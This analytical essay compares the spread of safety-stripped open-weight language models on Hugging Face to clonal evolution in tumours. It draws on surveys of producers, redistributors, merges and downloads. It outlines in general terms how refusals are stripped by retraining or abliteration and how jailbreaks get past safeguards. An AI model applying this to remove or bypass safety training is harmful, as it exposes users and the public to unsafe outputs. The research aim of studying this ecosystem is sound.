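# How human adopters drive the spread of safety-stripped AI models, and what this does to the comparison with cancer

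## How variants spread in a tumour, and what a safety-stripped model is

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the trained numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run, alter and republish it. Developers of the major open-weight language models usually train them to refuse certain requests before release. Some people who download these models remove the refusals and publish the result, usually under the label "uncensored" or "abliterated". A safety-stripped derivative resembles a cancerous cell in that it descends from a normal ancestor, has lost a restraint that the ancestor had, and multiplies alongside copies of the original. How far the resemblance goes depends on what makes each of them multiply.

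### Somatic evolution

Somatic evolution is mutation and selection among the cells of a single body. The pathologist Peter Nowell gave an influential account of this process in cancer in *The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations* (1976). He proposed that a tumour starts when one normal cell partly escapes the controls on its growth and so gains an advantage over its neighbours. That cell's descendants form a clone, which is genetically unstable, so new variants keep appearing in it. Nearly all of these die, because their metabolism is worse or because the immune system destroys them. Occasionally a variant has a further advantage, and its descendants become the majority until a still better variant appears.

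Nowell gave three kinds of evidence that a tumour's cells descend from a single ancestor. In many tumours, every cell has the same abnormal set of chromosomes. Each cell in a woman's body uses only one of its two X chromosomes, and in normal tissue some cells use one and some use the other, but in a tumour all the cells typically use the same one. Tumours of antibody-producing cells almost always make a single antibody.

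A clone can grow at its neighbours' expense without dividing faster than they do, if fewer of its cells die. *Clonal Evolution in Cancer* (Greaves and Maley, 2012) compares the doubling time of cancer cells, about one to two days, with that of whole tumours, about 60 to 200 days. The gap implies that the vast majority of cancer cells die before they can divide, which Greaves and Maley attribute to severe competition for space and resources. The review *Nothing in cancer makes sense except…* puts the size of a malignant clone that has spread through the body at around 10^11 cells. Reaching that size from one cell takes about 37 doublings. This would take five to ten weeks at the cells' doubling rate, but takes roughly six to twenty years at the tumour's, or longer if growth slows as the tumour gets bigger, which it often does. Most clones that begin to grow this way never become malignant.

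A single cancer can contain hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of mutations, most of which do nothing for the cell. Cancer biologists call the useful ones drivers and the rest passengers. A passenger becomes common only because it is in the same cell as a driver, so the fact that a mutation is common does not show that it helped. As evidence that a mutation is a driver, researchers look for whether it accompanies the growth of clones and recurs across many separate tumours more often than the background mutation rate would produce. Then they test what it does. Similarly, a popular AI model that lacks refusals may be popular because of some other property that came in the same file.

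### How fast a clone takes over

The mathematics is short. Suppose that the mutant cells grow at a rate r₁ and all the other cells at a rate r₂, and write s for the difference, r₁ − r₂. The ratio of mutants to others then grows as e^(st). If x is the clone's share of the whole population and x₀ its share at the start, that ratio is x/(1 − x), so

x / (1 − x) = (x₀ / (1 − x₀)) · e^(st)

A clone that makes up 1% of the population and has an advantage of s = 0.1 per week starts at a ratio of 1 to 99 with the rest of the population. It reaches half the population when the ratio is 1 to 1, which requires e^(0.1t) = 99, so t = ln(99)/0.1, or about 46 weeks. Its share follows an S-shaped curve, reaching 10% after about 24 weeks and 90% after about 68, so an observer would see very little for roughly the first five months.

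Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, argues that s is a difference between two growth rates, measured per unit of time, and criticises reporting a ratio instead. A mutant that grows at 0.3 among cells that grow at 0.2 gains share at the same rate as a mutant that shrinks at 0.1 among cells that shrink at 0.2, if both start from the same share. In the second case the mutant's share rises while its numbers fall. A variant can also double in number and still lose share if everything around it multiplies faster. To tell whether a variant has an advantage, one therefore needs its rivals' count as well as its own.

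Real clones roughly follow this curve. In *The longitudinal dynamics and natural history of clonal haematopoiesis*, Fabre, de Almeida and colleagues (2022) tracked 697 clones in the blood of 385 people aged 55 or over, for a median of 13 years. The clones were lines of mutated blood stem cells in people with no history of blood cancer, so they show somatic evolution before any tumour exists. The researchers fitted the S-shaped curve to each clone and found that 92.4% had expanded at a steady rate. The rate depended heavily on the mutation, from about 5% a year to more than 50%. A clone growing at 5% a year needs more than ninety years to go from 1% of the population to half of it, compared with about a decade at 50%. In tumours, the advantage of a single mutation may be very small. Greaves and Maley cite a modelling estimate of 0.4% for the average driver. If that is an advantage per cell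 generation, the same climb takes about 1,150 generations.

The formula assumes that s stays constant, but it often does not. Chevin notes that it can change as the population becomes crowded or as the variant becomes common. Mon Père, Terenzi and Werner (2026) suggest how much this matters in *The Evolution of Polyclonal Competition in Aging Hematopoiesis*, a new analysis of the same 697 clones. They fitted each clone separately and found that, among the successful fits, 67% were rising, 24% were falling and 8% had levelled off. Falling clones became more frequent with age, from 18% of the total at age 63 to 41% at age 88. In their model, a clone grows in proportion to its own fitness minus the average fitness of the whole cell population. As fitter clones appear, the average rises, and a clone that once outgrew the normal cells starts to shrink even though it has not changed. So many falling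 clones are hard to reconcile with the steady expansion that Fabre and colleagues reported. Part of the disagreement may come from method, because Fabre and colleagues tied a clone's estimated growth rate to the mutation it carried.

A variant's fitness also depends on its surroundings. Bacevic, Noble and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy*, bred colorectal cancer cells that could resist a drug that blocks cell division. With enough of the drug present, ordinary cells stopped growing or died while the resistant ones kept growing, so the resistant cells had a positive s. Without the drug, they grew more slowly than the ordinary cells, so their s was negative. When the cells grew in three-dimensional clumps and had to compete for room, a low dose held back the resistant cells better than a high dose did, but this did not happen in flat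 cultures. For these reasons, fitness means the expected rate at which a variant leaves copies, relative to its rivals in the same environment.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Nothing in the formula is specific to cells. The general statement of what natural selection requires comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gives three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
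2. Differences in fitness: different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations.

The population will evolve as long as all three conditions hold. Lewontin later put the third in terms of traits, saying that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reprints his statement.

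Lewontin deliberately kept the conditions general. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, and he says explicitly that cultural inheritance would work as well as genetic inheritance. They also don't specify why one kind reproduces more than another, or require that resources be scarce. For example, two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster. Lewontin counted tumours among his examples. In a tumour, the feedback that normally limits cell division fails, and certain cell types multiply and crowd out the rest. A later article, *Cancer stem cells as ‘units of selection’*, applies the three conditions to cancer cells but adds that cells differ in how long they can go on producing descendants, so a cell's capacity to keep replicating may be critical in determining which cells selection effectively acts on.

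Lewontin says that entities "that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve". The requirement that they reproduce is easy to overlook because it is always met in biology.

### Open weights and trained refusals

A language model is one or more files containing billions of numbers, together with a program that uses those numbers to turn input text into output text. With a closed model, the developer keeps the files on its own servers, and users send in text and get text back. With an open-weight model, the developer releases the files. Well-known open-weight families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, and the models of the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put these models less than a year behind the leading closed models.

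Models refuse requests because they were trained to. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes the two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the model's weights directly from people's preferences, without a second model. Both methods spread the tendency to refuse through the same numerical weights that hold everything else the model can do, so the model file has no separate safety component.

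Safety training is only one layer of protection for a closed model. The *International AI Safety Report* describes how developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. A person who runs an open-weight model at home gets the safeguards from training but not the provider's filters or monitoring.

People remove this layer. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) defines uncensoring as deliberately stripping refusal behaviour from the weights, as opposed to disabling an external filter. One way is to retrain the model on examples in which it complies, and another is abliteration, which edits the weights directly to suppress the internal signal that refusal depends on. The base model is the published model that someone starts from, and the producer is the person who removes the safeguards and publishes the result.

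Safety-stripped models comply with unsafe requests far more often than unmodified models do, but they still refuse some, and unmodified models comply with some. Sokhansanj gave unsafe requests to 20 representative modified models and to unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unmodified models with 19.2%. The prompts were synthetic, and the figures measure how often the models complied, not how much harm their answers could do.

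Stripping a model changes its weights, whereas jailbreaking leaves them as they were. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks an intact model into an answer it would normally refuse, for instance by setting up a role-play or putting the request in code. The *International AI Safety Report* says that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. People can share the prompt, but the next user still starts with a model that refuses, and the provider may be able to block the trick. Anyone who copies a stripped model's file gets the alteration without any skill or effort, and nobody can withdraw it from a copy on a private computer. The alteration is therefore heritable in Lewontin's sense, unlike the effect of a jailbreak.

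### Quantised copies, merges and hosts

Downloading a file copies it exactly, but many of the copies in circulation differ from the original because people convert the models to make them easier to run. They usually do this by quantisation, which stores each weight at lower numerical precision. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which requires an expensive graphics card, and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which an ordinary laptop can run. Quantising can reduce accuracy, but Sokhansanj judges that the result is generally good enough for most practical purposes. Many quantised copies use GGUF, a file format optimised for consumer hardware. The person who publishes such a copy often had no part in removing the safeguards. 10a Labs treats these redistributors as a separate group from the producers and classes their output as "compressed redistribution".

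A merge is a model that someone makes by combining the weights of two or more existing models. 10a Labs describes merges that blend a stripped model with others to improve abilities such as reasoning. A merge therefore has more than one parent, unlike a tumour cell, which has only one. Greaves and Maley compare a cancer to a single-celled species that reproduces asexually.

Most of this traffic goes through Hugging Face, a public platform where companies and individuals post model files, each in a repository with its own page. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyses 1.86 million models on the platform, arranging them in family trees and using terms from evolutionary biology such as "inheritance and mutation of traits". It finds that models from the same family resemble one another significantly, which is the pattern to look for under Lewontin's third condition. The stripped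 versions are on the same platform as the originals, and CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* puts their number in the thousands. Some are easier to obtain than the originals because, according to Sokhansanj, third parties who repost a model may not require the login or access key that the original developer does.

Ollama is both a program for running models on one's own computer and the registry from which that program downloads them. A software developer can build on a model in the registry with a single command. Adopters (the people and organisations that choose a model to run, build on or offer to others) may therefore get a model through Ollama without ever visiting the page where its producer first posted it.

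A tumour cell copies itself by taking in nutrients, duplicating its DNA and dividing. If a mutation makes the cell divide more often or die less often, its clone grows without anyone having chosen it. A model file, by contrast, stays on a disk until a person, or a program that a person set up, downloads, converts, merges or installs it. The formula for a clone's share could still describe how a stripped model gains on its base model, but the growth rates would have to come from something other than the file.

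## Who makes, repackages and merges safety-stripped models

After someone produces a safety-stripped model, one or more other people usually redistribute it, and sometimes someone merges it with other models. The fullest account of who does this work is a 10a Labs survey, published in September 2026, of stripped models posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026.

### Counting stripped models

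10a Labs searched the platform's listings for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and also collected everything that 15 known prolific producers had posted. This returned 17,727 repositories. OpenAI's model GPT-5 then sorted them into five classes:

| Class | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| Compressed redistributions | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Malicious training datasets | 178 |
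| False positives | 5,367 |

Compressed redistributions are repackaged copies of models that were already stripped.

The counts are approximate. GPT-5 labelled the models in a single pass, and 10a Labs neither checked its labels against human judgement nor measured how many stripped models it missed. If GPT-5 often confused copies with originals, both totals and the average number of copies per original are wrong. The search also relied on keywords, so it would miss a stripped model with an ordinary name and description unless the model came from one of the 15 producers whose accounts 10a Labs collected in full. This may make production look more concentrated than it is. The figures count repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, so the same file posted by two people counts twice.

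Two earlier surveys found totals in the same range. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found 8,608 repositories up to September 2025, also by keyword, but its keywords included "roleplay", so the total probably includes some models that nobody stripped. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 by tracing how models descend from one another. That total covers any model without safeguards, including some that never had any, such as an early model that Mistral released without moderation. All three surveys found thousands of these repositories, but they define them too differently for their totals to show how a single population grew.

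### Producers

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers. Of these, 61% published only one stripped model, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals, an average of about 49 each.

In 2023, the early producers took collections of example conversations, deleted those containing refusals, and retrained a model on the rest. This requires a suitable dataset and some computing time, but it can be inexpensive. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-weight model for under $200. Abliteration, which spread from 2024, let producers skip the retraining, although they still needed to understand a model's internal workings. In late 2025, a publicly available program automated the whole process.

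Output rose sharply after that. 10a Labs found no models made with the program in October 2025 and 132 in November, which was more than half of that month's originals. Producers published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055. People who used the program were also more likely to make more than one model. About 49% stopped at one, compared with 69–75% of those who retrained models.

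The program accounts for only part of the increase. Its users made 54% of the new originals in the first quarter of 2026. If that share held for the whole four and a half months, people using other methods published about 155 originals a month, still well above 89. Some of those 155 may have been made with the program, because 21% of all the originals in the survey have no information about how they were made. On the other hand, some of the program's users would presumably have found another method if it hadn't existed. The figure of 89 is also an average over nearly two years, and Sokhansanj found that monthly releases were growing for much of that time, so the rate just before the program appeared was probably higher.

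Producers mostly choose base models that people can run at home. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs found. Some production is commercial. One company that sells access to AI models commissioned a stripped model from an established producer and now sells stripped models alongside conventional ones.

### Redistributors

Most people who copy stripped models do not make them. 10a Labs counted at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of producers also redistribute. It saw no explicit coordination between the two groups, and redistributors take models from producers' public pages. A mutated tumour cell copies itself, whereas someone other than a stripped model's maker usually decides whether to copy it.

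Copying is far more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, with 2,905, 936 and 364 respectively. The holder of the third account claims to belong to the team that runs the largest, so the three accounts may represent only two independent operations. Sokhansanj found similar concentration using different keywords and an earlier cut-off date. In that survey, the same leading account held 18.5% of the repositories, and the 20 accounts with the most downloads held 54%.

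These three accounts choose what to copy in different ways, according to 10a Labs:

- The largest runs a semi-automated conversion service and takes public requests. Users have opened about 3,000 discussions on its request page.
- The account with 936 copies, which is no longer on Hugging Face, picked out models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring.
- The account with 364 copies converts models of all kinds, more than 26,000 so far, and the stripped ones are incidental.

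How a redistributor chooses models to copy affects whether a stripped model becomes more common relative to others. If the redistributor searches for the word "uncensored", the model gets copied because its refusals were removed. If the redistributor converts nearly everything, the stripped and unmodified models each gain a copy, so the stripped model's share of the population stays the same. When users request copies, the outcome depends on what they ask for.

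10a Labs reports that stripped models make up 80% of the largest account's output and 74% of the output of the account that searched by keyword, which would mean that both strongly favoured them. I would expect the share for the account with 26,000 conversions to be calculated the same way, but 10a Labs gives 6%, while 364 stripped models out of 26,000 is only 1.4%.

 The other two percentages may therefore be unreliable as well.

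10a Labs emphasises the average of 2.4 copies per original, but the number varies widely between producers. The most prolific one published 192 originals, and other accounts made about 1,800 compressed copies of them, or 9.4 each. That leaves about 6,360 copies for the remaining 3,279 originals, or 1.9 each. Some of these were also heavily copied, including the one that the company commissioned, which has 73 copies. A typical original may well have one copy or none, but 10a Labs gives no median.

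These models clearly reproduce at different rates, which is Lewontin's second condition. However, all of them are stripped, so the missing refusals cannot explain why one producer's models had nearly five times as many copies as everyone else's. The reason could be the producer's choice of base models, how well the models worked after the edit, or the producer's reputation. Age could matter too, since older models have had more time to be copied.

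Most compressed copies probably have no descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* maps the descendants of one IBM base model, which had 18 direct derivatives. Five were retrained versions and 13 were compressed (quantised) copies. Only two of the 18 had descendants, and both were retrained versions. One reason, according to Sokhansanj, is that further modification works much less well on compressed weights. People therefore tend to build new models from the uncompressed original and use the compressed copies to run the model.

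Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other leading platforms. 10a Labs counted copies only on Hugging Face, so its count is too low by an unknown amount.

### Whether copies keep the alteration

Lewontin's third condition is heredity. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that models in the same family resemble each other, but this resemblance is in their listings and descriptions, such as their licences and languages. It doesn't show that related models behave alike, which someone would have to test by running them.

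Sokhansanj tested 20 stripped models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. He chose the stripped models from the 8,608 repositories in the survey, favoring large and recent ones and covering most of the major base families. An AI model drafted the requests and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. He avoided the well-known safety benchmarks because producers might have used those same requests to remove the refusals. All but three requests were plain questions or instructions with no attempt at a jailbreak. GPT-5 classified the answers, counting partial compliance as compliance. Its classifications matched Sokhansanj's own for 99.3% of a sample of 300 answers.

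In this test, compliance averaged 80.0% for stripped models and 19.2% for unmodified ones. (10a Labs quotes 74.1% for the stripped models, from an earlier preprint of the same study.) The difference was largest for requests for material such as phishing scripts, where compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, and smallest for requests that invited biased answers. The stripped models also remained coherent, with errors or nonsense in only 3.2% of their responses.

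A weakness of the comparison is that, judging by their names, only four of the 20 stripped models descended from the unmodified ones in the test. Base models differ in how readily they refuse, and one of the unmodified models complied with 39% of the requests while none of the others exceeded 18%. The choice of base models could therefore explain some of the gap between the two groups, but at 61 percentage points the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

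Sokhansanj's test shows that compressed copies of safety-stripped models can inherit the alteration. Twelve of the 20 stripped models tested were quantised (compressed) copies, and the second most compliant model was a copy with its weights stored at 5 bits each. The stripped models' compliance rates had a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, which is too small for even one of the 20 to have fallen back to the unmodified average. The test did not pair copies with their own originals, so it doesn't establish whether compression changes compliance slightly.

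Lin and colleagues used inheritance to find uncensored models. They mapped a network of 17,104 models, linking each one to the models and datasets its maker had derived it from. Starting from 1,218 known uncensored models, they trained a program to infer the status of the rest from their ancestry and the text of their descriptions. The program can identify a model whose page doesn't mention refusals, if the page names an uncensored parent and a harmful dataset. The researchers checked a random sample of 84 models that the program had labelled uncensored and confirmed all 84, which suggests that at least 96% of those labels were right. This check didn't measure how many uncensored models the program missed.

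### Merging as recombination

In the simplest kind of merge, each weight in the new model is an average of the corresponding weights in its parents:

θ_merged = a · θ_A + (1 − a) · θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the parents' weights, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the first parent contributes. Merging this way requires no training. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models* that people can merge the resulting model again, since it has the same size and structure as its parents.

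Merging resembles genetic recombination, in which sexual reproduction combines genes from separate lineages in one individual. Through merging, a stripped model may gain another model's reasoning ability. Tumour cells ordinarily cannot combine traits this way, so two useful mutations that arise in different cells remain in separate clones, which then compete. Unlike recombination, which passes on each gene whole from one parent or the other, averaging dilutes whatever the parents do not share. With a = 0.5, an edit that only one parent carries enters the merged model at half strength, which may or may not be enough to stop the model refusing.

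The most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test was a merge. One of its parent models was also in the test and refused more often. Sokhansanj takes this as a sign that merging can make a model less safe than its parents, but this is only one case, and the extra compliance may have come from another parent. Merges make up only 4.4% of the repositories that 10a Labs associated with removing safeguards, and most of these merges involve Llama or Mistral models.

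Hu and colleagues compare repeated merging to artificial selection. A plant breeder crosses the plants with the most desirable traits, then crosses the best of their offspring. People who merge models can likewise merge ones that do well on tests, then merge the best of the results. The researchers traced one high-scoring merged model back through 14 generations of merges. Its first-generation ancestors averaged 73.6 on six tests, and the model itself scored 76.9. More than nine-tenths of that improvement had happened by the ninth generation.

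To explain why progress stalls, Hu and colleagues define a measure called model kinship. They subtract the base model's weights from each parent's weights, which leaves only the changes that people have made since, and then calculate how similar the two sets of changes are:

kinship = sim(θ_A − θ_base, θ_B − θ_base)

The function sim can be a correlation coefficient, in which case two parents with the same changes have a kinship of 1. In the 14-generation lineage, the parents in the final merge had a kinship of 0.98, so neither had much to add to the other. Hu and colleagues compare this to inbreeding. The comparison is loose, because inbred animals are often less healthy than their parents, while late merges mostly just stop producing improvements.

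They also ran the process themselves, starting from three models with the same base. Merging only the top scorers in each round produced a best average score of 68.72. Adding merges with less closely related models raised it to 69.13. Choosing which models to merge at random gave 68.55, so careful selection gained little over chance in this experiment.

How far the parallel with breeding applies to ordinary users is uncertain. Hu and colleagues describe merging by the wider community as largely random in one passage and mostly guided by performance in another, and only the second resembles breeding. People who choose by performance look at test scores, not at whether a model refuses requests. If they pick a stripped model as a parent because it scores well, its missing refusals may be passed on like a passenger mutation, without having helped the model get chosen.

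### New base models

Averaging works only if the parents' weights correspond one to one, so people generally merge models that descend from the same base. When a developer releases a base model with a new structure, nobody can merge an existing stripped model into it. The new model has its own trained refusals, which someone has to remove separately.

Producers routinely strip new base models. Sokhansanj found that the number of stripped models jumped after major releases, including Llama 2 and Mistral's models in 2023, and that growth slowed in 2025, when fewer notable base models appeared. One producer in 10a Labs' survey used an automated program on 72 families of base model in 79 days. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer open-weight models and included eight stripped models that others had already published.

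The mix of base models has changed as a result. Chinese models were the source of 1% of new repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of these are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs attributes the shift to availability rather than a preference for Chinese models, since several leading producers still work mainly with Western ones. Sokhansanj found that the share of Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% to 1.4% after March 2025, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. He suggests that refusals may be harder to remove from Phi models, but he did not test this.

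Stripped models therefore differ from a tumour in their ancestry. Nowell's evidence indicated that all the cells of a tumour descend from one altered cell. Stripped models come from many separate alterations, even allowing for originals that start from a model someone else had already stripped. More than a quarter of the stripped models in 10a Labs' survey are originals rather than copies or merges. In this respect they are more like cancer across many patients, where each case starts separately from a normal cell.

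*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that, across Hugging Face as a whole, two models retrained from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. This suggests that changes to models are frequent and tend to go in the same direction, as they would if many people wanted similar things from the same base model.

Recurrence across many separate tumours is evidence that a mutation is a driver, but this reasoning does not work for stripped models. Producers remove refusals on purpose, so the alteration would recur in one base model after another even if nobody copied the stripped models.

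## How widely safety-stripped models are downloaded

Downloads are the closest available measure of how many people want safety-stripped models, since the number of models produced does not show demand. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which covers Hugging Face up to 9 September 2025, counted 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million downloads in total.

Hugging Face had over 2 million models at the time, so these were about 0.4% of them. Together they had slightly more downloads than one popular ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million. Hugging Face gave no download figure for 837 of the repositories. If people downloaded those as often as the rest, total downloads would be about 47.7 million.

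However, the 8,608 repositories probably include some models that nobody stripped. 10a Labs discarded 30% of its own search results as false positives. At the same rate, about 6,000 of Sokhansanj's repositories would remain, though this is only a rough guide because the two surveys used different keywords. The effect on his download total is harder to guess, because a few popular models that nobody stripped could account for millions of downloads.

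### Later counts of repositories

Sokhansanj's download total appears to be the most recent for all safety-stripped models, although it is now over a year old. Later figures count repositories rather than downloads. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, reported over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 for July 2026.

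| Source | Data to | What it counted | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Language models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Language models that matched keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Stripped models, copies, merges and malicious datasets posted since January 2024 | 12,360 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
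| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated or uncensored, or with the name of the automated stripping program | Over 6,500 |

The lower figures after March 2026 don't show that stripped models became rarer. A search by tag misses untagged copies, and 10a Labs' total includes models that have since disappeared, such as the 936 copies from the redistributor who is no longer on Hugging Face.

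The tenfold rise in abliterated models is partly due to producers switching from retraining to abliteration, so some of the 6,000 would have been made by retraining if abliteration didn't exist. Abliterated models now outnumber safety-stripped models made in other ways, according to research by NCITE, an American counterterrorism research consortium, cited by WXXI News.

10a Labs found that uploads grew to a peak of between 879 and 1,077 models a month in early 2026. The average over the whole period, which began in January 2024, was about 475 a month.

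Hugging Face was also growing. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories in November 2026, roughly 60% more than when Sokhansanj did his survey. The number of stripped models would have had to grow by about the same percentage to keep their share. Excluding datasets, 10a Labs' total is 12,182 models. Hugging Face presumably had between 2 million and 3.27 million models in March 2026, which would put the stripped models' share between 0.37% and 0.61%. Sokhansanj's figure of about 0.4% falls within that range, so the two surveys don't show whether the share rose or fell.

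### What a download count measures

Hugging Face publishes each repository's download count for the past month and for all time, but not how many different people downloaded the model. Someone who downloads a model to a laptop and uses it for years adds one download to the count, while someone who runs it on rented cloud servers may add another every time a new server starts. Sokhansanj therefore treats the figures as a measure of how much models are distributed, not of how many people use them.

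Software also downloads models automatically. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. It found that models from before 2023 had a disproportionate number of downloads, mainly because outdated automatic software keeps loading them without using them. For example, one program for running language models downloads a small, old model whenever its developers' automated tests run.

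This may have affected the download figures in Lin and colleagues' survey. The models in that survey averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, which is four times Sokhansanj's figure even though the data are from two months earlier. Seven of the ten most popular models had no safeguards when their developers released them, and these seven account for 73 million of the downloads. Four of them are early GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, the sort that software might still load automatically. Without the seven, the total is still about 107 million. Much of the remaining difference may come from Lin and colleagues' broader definition, which includes many models made for erotic role-play.

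Averages also overstate how often a typical model is downloaded. Only 7.9% of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had more than 10,000 downloads, and 25 had more than a million. At least nine in ten were therefore below the average of 15,461.

People can inflate download counts deliberately. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a malicious repository that imitated an OpenAI model and reached about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, as many as 44 average repositories in Sokhansanj's survey combined. Someone is suspected of inflating the number to make the repository look trustworthy. The fake was not a stripped model, and I know of no evidence that download counts for stripped models have been inflated on a large scale, but Sokhansanj could not have screened for inflation using public figures.

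Even a real download doesn't show that anyone ran the model. ThreatRoundup reports that malspark, which carried out the scan of 3.27 million repositories, found five "uncensored" models containing malware or malicious instructions. They had 2,428 downloads in total, and malspark referred to "2400+ victims" in its headline. But two of the models accounted for 1,946 of those downloads, and their publisher added the malware's trigger only the day before malspark took its count. People who had downloaded them earlier had the malware but nothing to set it off.

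Download counts also leave out a lot of use. If a company downloads a stripped model once and lets customers use it online, this counts as one download however many customers there are. Sokhansanj thinks this matters little, because he found only one uncensored model among the 529 on a large service offering hosted models. The counts also exclude files that people pass to each other directly and downloads from other sites, though Sokhansanj argues that the alternatives to Hugging Face are much less popular.

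He doesn't name Ollama among the alternatives, though it may be the most important one. 10a Labs looked at 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend stripped models. The instructions for 43% of them mentioned Ollama, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Some of the Ollama mentions may refer only to the Ollama program, which can run models from elsewhere. But Hugging Face's count doesn't include models that people install from Ollama's own registry.

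The published totals include repeated and automatic downloads but miss downloads from other registries. These errors go in opposite directions, and there is no good estimate of how large either is for stripped models.

### Share of all downloads

Longpre and colleagues give two totals for downloads across the whole platform, 2.2 billion in their abstract and 1.7 billion in their introduction. Sokhansanj's count of 43.1 million downloads for stripped models is 2.0% of the first total and 2.5% of the second. Stripped models make up 0.4% of repositories, so this would mean that people download them about five times as often as the average model.

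However, the studies counted downloads differently. Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, had access to records that outsiders cannot see. They counted each user at most once a day for each model and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Sokhansanj had only the raw public figures, which include all repeat downloads.

The difference is probably large. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in September 2024, and a year later its raw count was 38.4 million. But it is not on Longpre and colleagues' list of the ten most-downloaded models released in the year to August 2025. The tenth model had 0.8% of the downloads, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct must have had about that or less. Even if that percentage referred to the full 2.2 billion downloads, it would be at most about 18 million, less than half the raw count.

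This gives a rough way to correct the share. Together, the stripped models had 1.12 times as many raw downloads as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If repeats inflated both counts by the same factor, the stripped models' share was at most 1.12 × 0.8%, or about 0.9%. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. For example, if more people run stripped models at home and fewer run them on cloud servers, there would be fewer repeats to remove and the share would be higher.

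On this estimate, stripped models may still have about twice as many downloads as the average model, but that average is low because many models are rarely downloaded. Of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face when Longpre and colleagues did their study, more than a million had fewer than 200 downloads. A comparison with other text-generating models would be fairer. Judging by the most popular models, text-generating models accounted for about 20% of downloads in 2025. If that share holds across the platform, stripped models accounted for at most about 5% of text-generating model downloads.

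All of these figures are running totals, but the formula for a clone's share requires growth rates. A total accumulated over several years could come from a population that is still gaining on its rivals or from one that gained early and then stalled. To tell which, researchers would have to record the counts for stripped and ordinary models at regular intervals.

### Concentration

A few accounts get most of the downloads. Sokhansanj found that the top five accounts had 60.6% of them, the top 10 had 76.8% and the top 20 had 85.8%. In his abstract, he gives the 60% figure for the top 5% of accounts (65 accounts), presumably by mistake, since the top 20 alone had far more than that.

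These shares and the number of repositories in each group give each group's average downloads per repository. The averages are slightly too low, because they count the 837 repositories with missing figures as having no downloads.

| Accounts | Share of repositories | Share of downloads | Average downloads per repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest redistributor | 18.5% | 21.5% | 5,800 |
| Rest of the top 20 | 35.5% | 64.3% | 9,100 |
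| Other 1,283 accounts | 46.0% | 14.2% | 1,500 |

The largest redistributor has many downloads mainly because it has posted many models. Its share of downloads is only a little higher than its share of repositories. But people downloaded models from the other 19 accounts in the top 20 about six times as often as models from the 1,283 accounts outside it.

Sokhansanj suggests that making reliable stripped models takes expertise and that users prefer accounts with established reputations. This is plausible, but older accounts have also had more time to accumulate downloads. One of the leading accounts in the survey belongs to someone who published many popular compressed models and has recently been less active. The ranking may therefore partly reflect what people were downloading a year or two earlier.

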